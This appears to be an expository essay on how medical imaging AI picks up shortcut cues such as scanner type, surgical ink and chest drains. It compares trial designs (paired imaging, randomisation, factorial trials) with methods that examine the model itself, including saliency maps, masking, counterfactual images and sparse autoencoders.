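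A model can give different results for two images of the same patient even when McNemar's test is non-significant. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* compared digital chest X-rays with smartphone photographs of the same X-rays on film. The software, which looks for signs of tuberculosis, gave different results for 9.5% of the pairs, but the test showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.58) because the disagreements went about equally in both directions. Researchers should therefore report the rate of disagreement alongside the test.

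Changing the scanner can also change image quality, and comparing patients with and without pneumonia helps to separate the two effects. A model that uses the scanner as a cue flags more patients on portable images, whether or not they have pneumonia, while poor image quality mainly makes pneumonia harder to detect. In the earlier example of poor portable images, the mixed model's gap shrank to 16 points among patients with pneumonia, but it would still be 30 points among patients without it. The 14-point difference is the loss from poor quality, 0.7 × (80% − 60%).

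An additional photograph costs a clinic very little. A second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation for no medical benefit, and an ethics committee would probably find a second CT scan harder to accept because the dose is much higher. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) doesn't use X-rays, but a second scan takes up scanner time and may require another injection of contrast dye.

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained two networks on breast MRI in which every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. Accuracy was 99% on validation images with the same arrangement, but 52% and 55% for the two networks on patients chosen without regard to the scanner. Won and colleagues could not tell the two scanner types' images apart by eye. Paired imaging, with the same women scanned on both machines, would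 expose the shortcut, because the networks had learned to call 1.5-tesla images positive and 3-tesla images negative.

### The same tissue on several scanners

Paired imaging is easiest in pathology, where a laboratory can rescan a glass slide without involving the patient. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) points out that comparing the same tissue across devices reduces the biological confounding that arises when comparing unrelated groups of patients.

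In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) used tissue from 2,875 patients in SCOT, a clinical trial in colorectal cancer. A British laboratory had cut, stained and scanned one section from each tumour. A Norwegian laboratory stained a second section and scanned it on five machines. The researchers trained classifiers on features from eight foundation models to predict each patient's outcome, then compared the predictions for different images of the same patient.

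On average, two images of the same patient received the same predicted outcome about 80% of the time with Hibou-L, the least consistent foundation model, 86% with Phikon-v2, and 90% to 93% with the other six. These averages include the British slide, which was a different section, with a different thickness and from a different laboratory, so the scanner didn't cause all of the disagreement.

Henriksen and colleagues then added two training penalties that discouraged the classifiers from treating images of the same tissue differently. Average agreement rose above 95% for all but Hibou-L and Phikon-v2. In a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUC for Virchow2 rose from 0.64 to 0.73, while agreement rose from 83% to 97%. The improvement suggests that reliance on technical details had been reducing accuracy, at least on that task. The work also shows that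 researchers can rescan a trial's stored tissue years later to test a model that didn't exist when the trial began.

This kind of dependence may not show up in AUC. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines and tested 14 networks. AUC was mostly similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so the choice of scanner could move a patient across a treatment threshold. Two of the five were the same scanner model, which provides a control for ordinary variation between machines.

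Other studies differ in how they measure disagreement:

- Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung specimens on six machines and predicted EGFR mutations. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the model's raw scores by the size of their mean. On the 224 test specimens, the average ranged from 0.32 to 0.45 across five foundation models. The ratio is hard to translate into patients, because it becomes very large when the mean score is close to zero.
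- Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned 480 regions of tissue on five machines. When they ignored which images showed the same tissue, the scanners' images overlapped so much that the differences looked minor. When they compared each image with its partner from a reference scanner, the scanners separated clearly in the network's features. They recommend reporting the worst agreement between any two scanners as well as the average.
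- *UWarp* (2025) compared the output of one breast cancer model on 50 slides, each scanned on five machines. Some pairs of scanners agreed better than others, and the 3DHistech machine had the lowest overall correlation with the rest.

Changing the stain is harder, because a laboratory can't normally apply 13 different stains to the same section. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses a public dataset, PLISM, that combines 13 stains with seven scanners, making 91 whole-slide images. Images that differ only in scanner show the same section, while images that differ in stain show neighbouring sections, which don't contain exactly the same cells. In one test, seven foundation models had to pick out the matching region from 256 candidates. They succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across scanners and 56% to 83% across stains.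 The lower figures across stains may partly reflect real differences between the sections.

This work doesn't prove that the models had learned shortcuts, since unfamiliar colours alone can change a model's output. But if a model's output stays the same when the scanner changes, the model can't be using the scanner as a cue. Researchers can plan such a test in advance, as they did for a prostate biopsy model in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*. Under its protocol, they will analyse 287 slides scanned on five machines and 503 scanned on two, and report the share of conflicting predictions for each pair of scanners.

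Radiologists have to rely more on comparing different patients. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* set the thresholds of three AI systems using images from one manufacturer's machines and applied them to images from another's. With thresholds set on Philips images, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers on GE images. With thresholds set on GE images, false positives on Philips images rose by 63% for one system and by more than 430% for the other two. The women at the different sites were similar in age, breast density and cancer rate, so the machine is a plausible cause. Other differences between the sites could also have contributed, and only imaging the same women on both machines would rule them out.

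### Letting chance decide who has the cue

If a second image is too burdensome, a trial can randomise how each patient's single image is taken. A computer could randomly assign patients who can safely use either scanner to the portable or the fixed machine. A dermatology clinic could randomise whether the dermatologist marks a mole before or after it is photographed. A radiology department could randomise the style of the marker on each X-ray.

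This breaks the cue-disease link, since patients with and without the disease are now equally likely to have the cue. If half of all patients are assigned to each scanner, even the pooled results expose the shortcut:

| Model | Sensitivity and specificity when doctors choose the scanner | Sensitivity and specificity when chance chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner rule | 80%, 90% | 50%, 50% |
| Mixed model (*w* = 0.3) | 80%, 90% | 71%, 78% |
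| Lung model | 80%, 90% | 80%, 90% |

The trial estimates the same Δ as paired imaging, but it does so from the difference in flag rates between two groups of patients. For the model that follows the scanner in a tenth of cases, the trial would need to recruit about 620 patients and compare the roughly 500 without pneumonia. That is more than twice as many patients as paired imaging needs, but each has only one X-ray.

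Researchers must compare patients by the scanner they were randomly assigned, even if staff didn't always use it. If a fifth of the patients assigned to the fixed machine seem too weak to travel and staff use the portable one instead, then with *w* = 0.3 the gap between the assigned groups shrinks from 30 points to 24. Comparing patients by the scanner actually used would put these weaker patients in the portable group and restore the confounding that randomisation removed.

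The result also applies only to patients who could use either machine. Doctors can't send someone on a ventilator to the radiology department for a trial, and a patient who can walk may get a poorer image if the computer assigns the portable scanner. Changing the marker or the order of marking raises fewer ethical difficulties because neither change has to affect the patient's care.

A brief search of preprints found no prospective trial that had randomised a suspected cue. The search didn't cover trial registries or medical journals, so such a trial may exist. Randomisation would be practical at least for markers and ink, since it would require little more than a computer-generated list and staff who follow it.

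### Randomising the cue and the model together

Randomising the cue shows how the model responds to it, but not whether the response affects patients. A factorial trial randomises both the cue and the use of the model, so it has four groups. Let *C* = 1 if chance assigns the cue and *M* = 1 if the doctor sees the model's output. The average result *R* in each group is

*R* = β₀ + β₁*M* + β₂*C* + β₃*MC*

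Here β₁ is the model's effect without the cue, and β₂ is the effect of the cue on ordinary care, for instance through poorer images. The interaction β₃ is the additional effect of the model when the cue is present:

β₃ = (*R*₁₁ − *R*₀₁) − (*R*₁₀ − *R*₀₀)

The first subscript gives the value of *M* and the second the value of *C*.

Suppose the trial measures how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia in patients who don't have it. Unaided radiologists make this mistake in 5% of these patients on either scanner. With the mixed model (*w* = 0.3), they also accept half of its false alarms about patients they would otherwise have cleared.

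| | Fixed scanner | Portable scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 5% | 5% |
| With the model | 8.3% | 22.6% |
| Effect of the model | +3.3 points | +17.6 points |

The interaction is 17.6 − 3.3 = 14.3 points, so the model does far more harm on portable images. Because the trial assigned scanners at random, neither the severity of patients' illness nor radiologists' use of portable X-rays as a sign of illness can explain this difference.

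Detecting an interaction takes a large sample. With equal groups, the estimate of β₃ has four times the variance of the estimate of the model's average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes four times as many patients, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times as many. In the example, the trial would need about 900 patients for a 90% chance of detecting the 14.3-point interaction. If the model followed the scanner in only a tenth of cases, the interaction would be 4.8 points and the trial would need about 7,000 patients, compared with 620 to detect the same shortcut in the model's output.

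A small interaction may also just mean that radiologists ignored the false alarms, so researchers should also report how the model's output changes with the cue, using the images from all four groups.

The average effect in a factorial trial differs from the effect the hospital would see in ordinary care. In the example, the model adds about 10 percentage points to the rate of wrong diagnoses when half of the patients without pneumonia have portable X-rays. In ordinary care only a tenth of them do, so the model would add about 5 points, assuming its effect with each type of scanner stays the same. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs the lower figure, while the interaction shows what could go wrong if the hospital's use of scanners changed.

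Researchers have already randomised the use of a model in radiology. In *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (2020), software checked emergency CT scans for bleeding in the brain, and each result had a 50% chance of being shown to the radiologist. A missing flag could mean that the software had found nothing, that it had not analysed the scan or that the trial had hidden the result, so radiologists couldn't treat it as reassurance. A factorial trial would also randomise a second factor, such as the scanner.

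A trial would need fewer readers if each worked both with and without the model. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) randomised the order in which participants annotated images with and without AI, and left 28 days between the sessions. It found no detectable carryover from the first session to the second (*p* = 0.554), but only 51 of the 68 enrolled participants completed both. A similar study could also vary the cue, though a study on stored images can't show whether patients receive better care.

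### Having the model read first

A trial can remove the cues that clinicians create, such as ink, calipers and chest drains, by having the model read the image before the clinician acts.

For moles, such a trial measures the model's sensitivity and specificity without the ink, the figures that matter if the model is to help with the first examination. These figures don't show how much the model depends on the ink. To measure that, the clinic would also need to photograph each mole after marking it, which would make this a paired-imaging study.

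Having the model read an image taken before clinicians examine the patient excludes ink, rulers, stickers and anything else they would add to the picture, so researchers don't need to name the cue. If accuracy is much lower than on images taken after the examination, the researchers know that something in the later images was helping the model, although they may not know what. Other conditions may also have changed, such as the time between the photograph and the diagnosis.

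To compare the two orders fairly, a trial could randomise days, as LungIMPACT did to test sorting the radiologists' queue. Patients seen on the same day share staff and equipment, so they provide less information than the same number of independent patients. With *m* patients a day and a correlation of ρ between patients on the same day, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that randomises patients individually. For 20 patients a day and a correlation of 0.02, that is 38% more patients.

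Chest drains are the clearest case for having the model read images before treatment. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) sorted test X-rays into those showing a pneumothorax with a drain, a pneumothorax without one, and neither. If the model read the first X-ray of each new patient in a trial, few of the images would show a pneumothorax with a drain. Patients would receive no additional radiation if doctors were going to take that X-ray anyway.

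A trial that required an X-ray before a chest drain was inserted would exclude patients who arrive with a drain from another hospital and those who need one before there is time for an X-ray. Delaying a drain or assigning one at random would be unethical. Comparing images from before and after insertion wouldn't isolate the effect of the cue either, because the drain lets air out of the chest, which changes the disease as well.

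Drain removal offers a better comparison because the lung should have re-expanded by then, so X-rays taken just before and just after removal would show nearly the same chest with and without a tube. If a radiologist confirms that neither image shows a pneumothorax, a model that flags one in the first image but not the second is probably responding to the tube. This test would add no radiation in hospitals that already take both X-rays, but it would measure the drain's effect only in patients who have recovered.

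### Cues that a trial cannot easily change

The table matches cues from the documented cases to the designs that suit them. These matches are judgements about feasibility, since researchers have tried only some of the designs.

| Cue | Suitable design | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Style of marker on an X-ray | Randomise the marker | Staff must follow the assignment |
| Portable scanner | Randomise patients who can use either machine | Excludes the sickest patients |
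| MRI field strength | Scan the same patient on both machines | Scanner time, and perhaps a second injection |
| Slide scanner | Rescan the same slide | Stain and tissue processing need separate tests |
| Surgical ink or ruler | Photograph before and after, or randomise the order | Repeat photographs to measure ordinary variation |
| Ultrasound calipers | Run the model on the live image | Software must have access to live images |
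| Chest drain | Run the model on the first X-ray, or compare images around drain removal | Doctors cannot withhold or delay the drain |
| Urgency of a hip X-ray | None that changes the cue safely | Doctors cannot assign urgency by chance |

All of these designs except reading first require someone to name the cue beforehand, and a trial can't randomise every property of an image. Searching stored data first can shorten the list of cues to test. Won and colleagues examined more than 100 features of patients, scanners and imaging protocols, and report results for five that they deliberately linked to the presence of a tumour in the training data. Networks trained without a deliberate cue had a test accuracy of 77% to 82%. Accuracy was between 69% and 77% when the cue was ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery, and between 52% and 55% when it was field strength or the vertical orientation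 of the image. A trial with room for only one paired comparison should probably use it to test the scanner.

When researchers can't change a cue in patients, they can edit it out of stored images. But the editing may make the images unnatural, and that alone could change the model's output.

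## The view that the model itself must be examined

The main argument for examining the model itself is that a trial protocol mostly covers cues that someone already suspects, so someone has to find out before the trial what the model's output depends on.

Developers of older systems knew what those systems responded to because they had written the rules. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes the M1000 ImageChecker, a mammography system that US regulators approved in 1998. Its developers programmed it to detect clusters of at least three bright spots, which suggest calcium deposits, and groups of lines radiating from one point, which suggest a mass. Anyone could compare those rules with what radiologists do. Developers don't write such rules for a neural network, so researchers have to work out what it responds to.

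*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that most machine learning studies in medical imaging don't test for shortcuts or report them. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the movements of the person asking the question. The review covered 173 papers published since 2010, analysed 37 in detail, and found many methods for detecting shortcuts in imaging models.

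### Saliency maps and their sanity checks

Saliency maps are heat maps like those Zech made of chest X-rays, showing how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Removal-based methods cover or blur part of the image and run the model again.

Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), illustrate gradients with a model so simple that the correct map is obvious:

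*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), the two weights. Suppose *x*₁, the brightness of a patch of lung, has a weight of 0.2, and *x*₂, the brightness of a metal marker, has a weight of 0.9. The map should then show the marker as 4.5 times as important as the lung.

Nobody knows the correct map for a deep network, so a map can look sensible and have little to do with the model. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a mapping method depends on the model at all:

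- In the parameter test, researchers make a map for the trained network, replace its weights with random numbers and make the map again. They can do this for all the weights, for a growing number of layers or for one layer at a time. The map should change, because random weights contain nothing the network learned.
- In the data test, they train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. The maps for the two networks should differ, because the second one has learned no real link between image and diagnosis.

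The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. With such a method, a map for a pneumonia model might outline the lungs even if the model relied on the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of the image. Grote notes that a later study replicated the finding with medical models.

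*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the parameter test shows, because that test's result depends on the images and the task. The paper proposes a different test in which each picture contains more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to recognise the digit and another the shape, so a good method should highlight different objects for the two networks. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this test.

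A method that fails on one type of image may therefore work on another, so developers who want to use saliency maps on chest X-rays should test them on chest X-rays. They could train one network to detect drains and another to detect pneumothorax from a balanced set of images, then check that the maps differ. Passing this test would be encouraging, but it wouldn't guarantee that the maps were right for a network that relied on both drains and signs of pneumothorax.

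Even an accurate saliency map describes only one image. Grote considers these maps very useful for spotting glaring shortcuts, such as a COVID-19 model's reliance on image markers, but of little help in understanding how a model works as a whole. Developers also tend to publish very few of them. DeGrave notes that several groups with COVID-19 models reported only one to three maps each, which seems unlikely to reveal a cue that affects only some patients.

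### Hiding the diseased region

A more direct test is to hide the part of the image where the disease should appear and see whether the model can still detect it. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from the public PadChest collection. It covered pneumonia, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and effusion (fluid around a lung).

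They trained separate networks on five versions of the images. One version was the full image. Two hid the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangular box, and two hid everything except the lungs, again using the outline or a box. The boxes were necessary because a blacked-out area in the shape of the lungs still shows how large the lungs are.

When the training and test images had the same masking, every version detected effusion with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93. Pneumonia was the hardest condition to detect with the lungs boxed out, but the AUC was still 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using more than these basic facts.

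These results show that the rest of the image contains enough information to predict disease, but not that a model trained on full images uses it. To find out, Sourget and colleagues tested the networks trained on full images on the masked ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images showing only the lungs. When everything outside the lung outline was masked, the AUC for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was close to or below 0.5.

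This is strong evidence of a problem but not proof of a shortcut, because some signs of disease lie outside the lungs. An enlarged heart is still visible when only the lungs are hidden, and effusion collects around the lungs, where the mask may cut it off. A network may also do badly on lungs surrounded by black because it was not trained on such images. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read masked images. The resident found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart. So the networks were mostly using features that a doctor would not recognise as signs of disease. The check had only one reader, who also found some of the full images difficult.

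They repeated the experiment on the Chákṣu collection of 1,345 retinal photographs, some of which show glaucoma. Specialists diagnose glaucoma by examining the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

| What the network could see, in training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Optic disc only, cut along its outline | 0.78 |
| Optic disc only, in a rectangular box | 0.64 |
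| Everything except the disc, cut along its outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except the disc, with a box removed | 0.44 |

A model that needs the disc can still be using a shortcut. Doctors look at the size of the cup, a hollow in the middle of the disc, relative to the whole disc. Disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images and left the healthy ones unchanged. The AUC of the network trained only on discs rose to 1.0, which suggests that it was responding to size. The enlarged area also included a rim of surrounding retina, which could have been a cue too. Disc size varies between populations, so a model that relied on it could do worse for patients from groups with few images in the training data.

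Comparing the networks' internal representations would have been misleading. For the retinal photographs, the full image's representation was much closer to that of the same image without the disc (cosine similarity 0.97) than to that of the disc alone (0.69), although the network needed the disc. The researchers suggest this is because the full image shares more pixels with the image without the disc than with the disc alone.

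Sourget and colleagues also made saliency maps of the chest X-rays with SHAP, a removal-based method that covers different combinations of patches to estimate how much each patch contributes to the prediction. Some maps showed that a pacemaker raised the predicted probability of an enlarged heart. Doctors understand that cue immediately, because patients with heart disease are more likely to have a pacemaker. A trial could easily record which patients have one.

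Saliency maps of images without the lungs highlighted patches near the edge for no apparent reason. A map may therefore show where an unsuspected cue is without showing what it is. Some cues may not appear as a location at all. Sourget and colleagues point out that SHAP might not detect noise that a particular scanner adds to the whole image. Saliency maps are so most helpful with cues that a doctor could have guessed.

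### Generated images that change the answer

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, while a counterfactual image shows how the image would have to differ for the output to change. DeGrave describes several ways of making counterfactual images. The simplest is to edit the image by hand. Such edits have shown that skin cancer classifiers can depend on the skin around a mole, a dependence that may or may not be a shortcut. Newer methods train an image-generating network to do the editing.

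For a melanoma classifier, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Researchers choose a photograph of a mole that the classifier considers harmless.
2. The generative network alters the photograph until the classifier considers the mole malignant. Its training favours realistic images that change the classifier's output.
3. Dermatologists compare the original with the altered version and describe what has changed.
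4. The researchers repeat this for many photographs and count the changes that keep appearing.

Counterfactual techniques alter an image to change a classifier's prediction, which helps researchers see what the classifier responds to. If the altered moles tend to have more irregular borders, the classifier is responding to a sign dermatologists use, but if they tend to have purple ink beside them, it may be relying on a shortcut. DeGrave applied several of these techniques to academic and commercial systems and reports severe flaws in how medical imaging models reach their predictions.

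Physicians can judge generated images only if they look real. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* tested this for retinal images, using the disease classifier to guide a diffusion model towards a different diagnosis. In a user study, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones.

Realistic counterfactual images can still mislead. If most of the pneumothorax images used to train the generator showed a drain, the generator might add a drain and a collapsed lung together. The classifier's answer would change, but researchers couldn't tell which addition had changed it without adding each one separately and running the classifier again. Even so, counterfactual images are probably the best of these methods for finding a visible cue that nobody suspected, because a physician can describe what changed without knowing in advance what to look for. They are less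 helpful when the change is too subtle for a physician to notice.

### Varying what the model encodes

Shortcut testing, which Brown and colleagues describe in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), alters the model instead of the image. Researchers choose an attribute, such as age, and train many versions of the model that encode it to different degrees. They can do this by adding age prediction as a second training task and either rewarding or penalising success at it. They then measure how accurately each version's representation predicts age and how much its performance differs between older and younger patients. If the differences grow as the encoding gets stronger, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.

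Brown and colleagues compared models that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. In the 24 models they had trained on balanced data, performance differed by an average of 1.6% for each decade of age. In the 43 models trained on biased data, it differed by 47%. These percentages follow from the fairness measure, which had an average of 0.0016 per year in the first group and 0.0384 in the second:

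e^(10 × 0.0016) ≈ 1.016

e^(10 × 0.0384) ≈ 1.47

A probe that recovered age from the representation could not have distinguished the two groups. Analysis of the final layer's weights in the fetal ultrasound experiment had supported a similar conclusion, but shortcut testing measures a consequence for patients. Its disadvantage is that researchers must name the attribute, have it recorded for every patient and retrain the model many times. A developer can do this, but a hospital that has bought a finished product usually can't.

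### Comparing the model with a detector of the cue

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) turns saliency maps into a statistical test called OSCAR. The test compares three networks: the test model that researchers want to check, a baseline trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and a network trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex.

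OSCAR makes a saliency map for each network and test image, divides every map into regions and ranks the regions by importance. It takes the median rank of each region across all images, which gives one ranking per network. If the test model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex predictor more than the baseline can explain. The measure is a partial correlation:

ρ = corr(*e*_test, *e*_sex)

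Here *e*_test is the part of the test model's ranking that remains after a regression on the baseline's ranking, and *e*_sex is the same for the sex predictor.

In an experiment on chest X-rays, researchers chose 10,000 training images so that, in all but 50, patients with effusion were women and patients without it were men. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one network design and just under 0.8 for another. It fell towards zero as they added more images that broke the pattern, so the measure tracked the strength of the shortcut.

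A probe recovered sex about equally well from one of the biased models (AUC 0.924) and its balanced counterpart (AUC 0.909), although the balanced model was much more accurate for the worst-served group of patients. This agrees with the results of shortcut testing.

OSCAR assumes that the images line up, so that each region shows roughly the same anatomy in every patient. It also averages over all images, which could hide a chest drain that is on the left in some patients and on the right in others. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers keep a separate map for each image and sort the maps into eight recurring patterns.

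On chest X-rays, the patterns the researchers linked to sex were mostly around the shadow of the breasts or below the lungs, while those linked to effusion were in the lungs. The researchers also used the patterns to identify patients whom the model was likely to misdiagnose. They estimated the error rate for each pattern on half of the test images, then ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained far more than 20% of the errors. A trial team could use such a ranking to choose images for a radiologist to inspect.

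The patterns were less informative on lymph node slides, where the suspected cue was the medical centre. Shortcut and disease regions were both spread across the image, as expected if the cue were the stain. The researchers also hid 32 of the 256 squares in each image to check whether the maps had identified the right regions. Hiding squares linked to the disease usually reduced accuracy more than hiding random squares. Hiding squares linked to the shortcut had inconsistent effects on the gap between groups of patients, and the gap widened on the lymph node slides. The researchers describe these tests as "not conclusive", partly because a masked image differs from anything in the training data.

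### Running many detectors at once

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, a preprint from April, combine more than 20 detection methods in one software package. It looks for information about an attribute *A* in a model's representation *E* beyond what the diagnosis *Y* explains:

*I*(*E*; *A* | *Y*) > 0

*I* is mutual information, which is zero when knowing the attribute provides no information about the representation. The package estimates it indirectly, with probes, clustering, fairness measures and other methods.

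Researchers benchmarked 13 methods for detecting shortcuts, 12 of them on artificial representations for which the correct answer was known. When the representations contained no shortcut, three methods indicated one every time. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 methods to agree eliminated the false positives. But when the researchers inserted a weak shortcut signal (an effect size of 0.2), only five methods indicated a shortcut, so the rule would have missed it. Three of those five were presumably the ones that always indicate a shortcut.

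On chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, six to eight of the 13 methods detected the patient's sex in the representations of seven networks. Three of the methods are unreliable because they also flagged artificial data with nothing in it. Without them, the count was three to five out of ten. Probes detected sex easily but missed race, which other methods flagged. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode race in a more complicated way. That is plausible, but the three unreliable methods were among those that flagged race most often.

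Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that an alarm doesn't show that a model relies on the attribute, so it is only a reason to investigate further. The software also needs labels for every attribute it tests.

### Finding chest drains without drain labels

Shortcut testing, OSCAR and ShortKit-ML can confirm a suspicion about a known attribute, but they could not discover a cue that nobody had recorded. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, came closer to doing so in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They trained a pneumothorax classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays, half showing a pneumothorax with a drain and half showing neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The classifier was a single layer on top of RAD-DINO, a large pretrained network for chest X-rays.

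The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. In the group with the worst results, the classifier's accuracy was 33.3%. This is worse than guessing, as expected of a classifier that follows the drain when a patient has only a drain or only a pneumothorax. The same classifier trained on balanced data had a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%.

Each number in a network's representation usually mixes several visual patterns. Fel and colleagues separated them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the representation as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. In this case the list had 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. The researchers then took these steps:

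1. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without one.
2. They had a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, describe what each feature highlighted and score it from 0 to 10. One set of instructions asked whether the feature marked a tube or a line. The other asked whether it marked a cue that was not evidence of pneumothorax.
3. They used the high-scoring features to sort X-rays into those that seemed to show the cue and those that didn't, and calculated the difference between the two groups' representations.
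4. They trained the classifier again with a penalty for depending on that difference.

In several configurations, the new classifier matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training. This matters more than the descriptions because it shows that the original classifier relied on what the features captured. The more general instructions also identified heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders, which nobody had labelled.

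The experiment relied partly on drain labels. The language model did not receive them, but the researchers used them to balance the 600 X-rays it helped sort and to choose the settings that worked best on a validation set. The general instructions also told the language model to look for medical equipment, a large hint since the cue was a tube. With 25 patients in each test group, one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The method is promising, but so far it has found a cue that radiologists have known about for years, in a dataset built to contain it.

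### Unfaithful maps, wrong features and new signs

Critics of this approach doubt that researchers can trust these methods. An unfaithful saliency map can raise a false alarm, or it can falsely reassure a developer by highlighting the lungs when the model relies on something else. Grote mentions that SHAP and counterfactual explanations also have reliability problems.

A method can also find the right region without revealing that the model relies on the wrong feature within it. Grote writes that saliency maps show clinicians "where to look but not what to see". In the glaucoma experiment, for example, a map that highlighted the optic disc would have satisfied most eye specialists even if the network was measuring only the size of the disc.

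The hardest case is a model that uses a feature doctors don't recognise. Grote notes that medical knowledge is incomplete and many diseases have no known biomarkers, so it can be hard to tell whether a model has found an artefact or a real pattern that people have overlooked. DeGrave gives the real examples of networks that can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is hard for eye specialists, and a patient's race from several types of scan. Researchers who tried to explain the retinal result found a few features that help to distinguish the sexes, but it is unclear whether the networks use them.

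The skin around a mole could be this kind of feature. It might be a shortcut if one clinic photographed most of the melanomas and its lighting gave skin a particular colour, but it might also be informative, because sun damage raises the risk of skin cancer. A dermatologist who saw a counterfactual image with altered background skin might not be able to tell which explanation was right.

### Suspects for a trial to test

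Supporters can reply that examining a model doesn't have to prove anything. It only has to supply suspects, which a trial can then test by recording or changing them. The methods differ in how well they could do this:

| Method | Must someone name the cue first? | Access needed | What it could give a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | No | Output for removal methods, internals for gradients | A region to investigate |
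| Masking | No, only the location of the disease | Output | A warning that the model may use something elsewhere in the image |
| Counterfactual images | No | Output, and internals for some generators | A visible change that physicians can name |
| Shortcut testing | Yes | Training data and the ability to retrain | A test of whether the model uses the named attribute |
| OSCAR and shortcut groups | Yes | Labelled training data and internals | Regions linked to the named attribute |
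| ShortKit-ML | Yes | The representation of each image | Attributes that the model may be using |
| Sparse autoencoder with a language model | Only in general terms | Internals | A list of described features |

A hospital testing a commercial product can usually see only its output, so it could use masking, removal-based maps and edited images. It would need the developer's help to use the other methods.

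The reply deals well with false alarms. If a map wrongly suggests that a model responds to the marker on an X-ray, a trial that randomises the marker will probably find no effect, and some effort will be wasted. More effort is wasted as the number of suspected shortcuts grows. Detecting a weak shortcut with paired imaging took about 270 patients at the usual 5% significance level. A trial of five suspected shortcuts would need a level of 1% for each to keep the overall risk of a false positive near 5%, and each comparison would then take about 390 patients. A long list of doubtful candidates is therefore not much use, and researchers should run the cheaper tests on stored images first.

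Examining the model before a trial does not help with cues that the examination misses. If saliency maps and probes do not reveal a cue, the trial protocol will not account for it. Cues such as scanner noise are especially likely to be missed because they have no location on a saliency map and no appearance that a physician could describe. Using several methods reduces this risk, but results from ShortKit-ML suggest that weak signals can escape most of them.

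When a model looks at the right region but uses the wrong feature, the reply works only if someone can name that feature precisely. A trial can't test for reliance on "the optic disc" in general, but it can test for reliance on the disc's size. Staff could measure the disc in every patient, and researchers could then compare results for healthy patients with large discs and glaucoma patients with small ones. Sourget and colleagues thought of testing size because specialists already knew that it doesn't indicate glaucoma by itself, so identifying the feature took medical knowledge as well as a method for examining networks.

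Researchers can sometimes use a trial to distinguish a new sign of disease from an artefact. If they suspect that the background skin reflects a clinic's lighting, staff can photograph the same patients under two kinds of light. If the prediction changes with the lighting, it depends at least partly on an artefact. If it stays the same, the lighting explanation becomes much less likely, but the feature could still be a cue from some other source. Showing that it is a real sign of melanoma would take separate research into the disease, such as following patients with and without the feature to see who develops a tumour. Researchers can't expect that from a trial of the model, and they may have to decide whether to use the model before they know.
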